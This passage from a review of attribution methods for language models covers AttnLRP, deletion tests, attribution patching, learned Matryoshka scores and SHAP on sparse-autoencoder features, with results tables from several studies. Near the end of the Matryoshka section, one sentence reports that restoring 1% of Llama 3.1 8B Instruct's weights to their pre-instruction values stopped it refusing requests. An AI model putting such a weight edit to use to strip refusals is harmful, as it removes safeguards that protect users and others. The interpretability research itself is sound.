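| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.321 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did far better than the other methods on Llama, but on GPT-2 both methods with fixed attention beat it. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components. The plain gradient matched AttnLRP on BERT but was close to random on Llama. How well a method does on one family of models is therefore poor evidence of how well it will do on another.

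Arras and colleagues also tested the signs of the scores, checking whether tokens in the subject scored above zero and all other tokens scored zero or below. LRP and AttnLRP did worse than random scores for every model. Arras and colleagues conclude that the check is at fault, because other words can also support the right verb form. The grammatical subject is only a proxy for the evidence that the model used, as an object mask is for a photograph.

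They also found an error in an earlier benchmark, whose labels marked the first subject in a sentence as the right one even when it belonged to another verb. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on the earlier study's measure.

### Deletion tests for generated text

Deletion tests on text can favour methods for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. One type of test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Huang and Chan (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, 2026) point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and so can do better even if it ranks the tokens no more accurately.

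Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power that brings their average to a chosen target, so that all methods keep the same number of tokens on average. Each score is the probability of keeping its token. If one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it keeps 1.2 tokens on average, while another that gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 keeps 2.4. Cubing the second method's scores gives about 0.73, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.03, which lowers its average to about 1.2 tokens. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0 to 1 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

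They also separate two effects of removing a token, the loss of its content and the change in attention weights. In one version of the test, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text. In the other, it keeps the weights from the original text, so the output changes mainly because the token's content is lost. LRP with fixed attention makes a similar assumption, which could favour it in the second version.

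On Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did well when the test removed high-scoring tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test still either keeps each token or replaces it with zeros, so the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data.

Attention weights alone can do surprisingly well in these tests. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with a supporting passage and zeroed tokens only in the passage. They scored each method by the probability of the correct answer with only its top-ranked passage tokens kept, minus the probability with those tokens zeroed. Attention weights averaged over the model scored 72.4, against 61.6 for integrated gradients, 1.8 for a random order and −3.3 for the gradient. The answers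 appear in the passage, so the model may mostly need to retrieve them, and attention shows where it retrieves them from. On the sentiment of film reviews, the averaged attention weights scored only 11.5.

Jantsch and colleagues' own method scored highest on both tasks, with 74.8 and 30.2. It uses the softmax expansion from AttnLRP, but the comparison does not include AttnLRP, so we can't tell how much the new parts add.

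### Explaining a model's mistakes

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to study why language models give wrong answers. The method attributed the difference between the logit of the first wrong token and that of a better alternative. The researchers collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. A failure qualified for analysis only if the alternative token put the model back on the path to a correct answer and the two logits differed by more than 1. Only about 200 qualified, so the results may not apply to mistakes that build up over many steps.

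In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that token, but it had no negative relevance in this model, though it did in a larger one. On three of the four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues judged that the heatmap alone was enough to identify the cause of the error in most cases, usually too little relevance on an important token. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained.

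These judgements depend on which tokens a reader expects to matter, but Tan and colleagues also tested the scores by masking tokens. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token. This shows that the tokens affected the mistake, though masking can also change a model's answer by damaging the prompt.

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, found that models that answer questions about images tend to make things up when the image receives little relevance. So at each step of generation, they adjusted the model's keys and values to raise the image's AttnLRP relevance while keeping the next-token probabilities close to the original ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on questions about whether an object is in a photograph rose from 79.8%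 to 87.9%. The share of caption sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. The experiment supports a link between relevance and use of the image, but it does not validate the score of any single token, because the adjustment changes many activations at once.

### Estimating the effect of replacing an activation

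Researchers also use attribution to find which internal components, such as attention heads, produce a behaviour. Activation patching tests this directly. Suppose a model completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt with the names changed, copies one component's activation from that run into a run on the original prompt, and measures how the output changes. The measured change includes the component's indirect effects through later layers, but patching takes a separate forward pass for every component.

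Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass. If h(b) is a component's activation for the original prompt, h(s) its activation for the second prompt, and ℓ the difference between the logits of the two names, the estimate is

(h(b) − h(s)) · ∂ℓ/∂h, with the derivative taken at the original prompt

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the original activation. It has the form of gradient × input with h(s) as the baseline. Researchers can measure the quantity it estimates by making the replacement, but they have no such way to measure a pixel's true contribution.

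Like gradient × input, the estimate fails under saturation. Suppose ℓ = tanh(h) and the original activation is 3, where the curve is almost flat. The table compares the estimates with the true effect for two replacement values.

| Method | Replacement of 0 | Replacement of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Gradient at the original activation | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.70 | 0.16 |
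| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| LRP, output divided by input | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The gradient misses nearly all of the effect. Integrated gradients comes close with enough points, but needs a backward pass for each. LRP-based versions, such as AttnLRP and RelP, keep the formula but change how the gradient passes through certain operations. In this example, they use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope of tanh, as in LRP-0, so the estimate is exact for a replacement of zero. For a replacement of 1, the estimate is almost three times the true effect, because most of the rise in tanh occurs below 1. LRP-based patching can correct for saturation in a single backward pass, but its accuracy depends on the replacement.

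### Learning the scores

An alternative is to learn the scores by making many replacements. *Matryoshka attribution* gives each component a score and trains the scores as follows:

1. Draw a random number k.
2. Keep the k highest-scoring components as they are and mix the activations of the others with those from the second prompt.
3. Adjust the scores so that the model stays closer to its original answer.

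The gradient at the first step of this training is gradient × input on the partly replaced model, and the average result of one step is a version of integrated gradients. Further training accounts for how components behave when others are also replaced.

The method leads the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. In a separate comparison on the benchmark's public test set, it beat gradient × input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and even replacing components one at a time. Like occlusion, replacing components one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, whereas the benchmark replaces many together.

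The benchmark's score measures how much of the original logit difference remains when only the top components keep their activations, averaged over sets of different sizes. The full model scores 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components produced a much larger difference than the model itself. These components push strongly toward the answer, but that is not the same as reproducing the model's behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this and add a measure of whether the original answer still beats the alternative, on which their method also did well. Since the training resembles both tests, the results support the method mainly for selecting sets of components.

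A second experiment applied the idea to weights. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training stopped the model from refusing requests, while its other abilities remained. The evidence here is the effect of the intervention, which doesn't depend on whether the individual scores are reliable.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features are easier to interpret than single neurons, and researchers can switch one off or strengthen it to see how the model's output changes.

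Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used such changes to check attributions. They took 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP and other methods to attribute each probe's prediction to the features. Then they strengthened 116 of the features one at a time and recorded the change in GPT-2 Small's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between the attribution scores and these changes.

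| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, same network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was weak but statistically significant, while its correlation with the direction was not distinguishable from zero. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. Treating agreement between the methods as evidence of their accuracy would therefore have been misleading.

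Averaging probably explains part of SHAP's failure to predict the direction of effects. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average activation. Over many similar sentences these differences nearly cancel, so the averaged score can lose the weight's sign. The weights themselves did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores and effects within each sentence, using only active features, SHAP's correlation with direction for the linear probe was 0.14, up from −0.31 with averaged scores.

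The attributions also explain the probe, whereas the interventions change the language model. A probe can use a feature that the model doesn't use to predict the next word, and even a perfectly accurate attribution of the probe would then disagree with the intervention. The low correlations show that one can't infer a feature's effect on the model from SHAP scores for a probe. They are weaker evidence of how well SHAP would explain the model's own output.

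Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the attributions scored 0.79 at distinguishing the features that had changed from the others (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. The attributions were for the edited sentence, where the deleted word's features were often no longer active.
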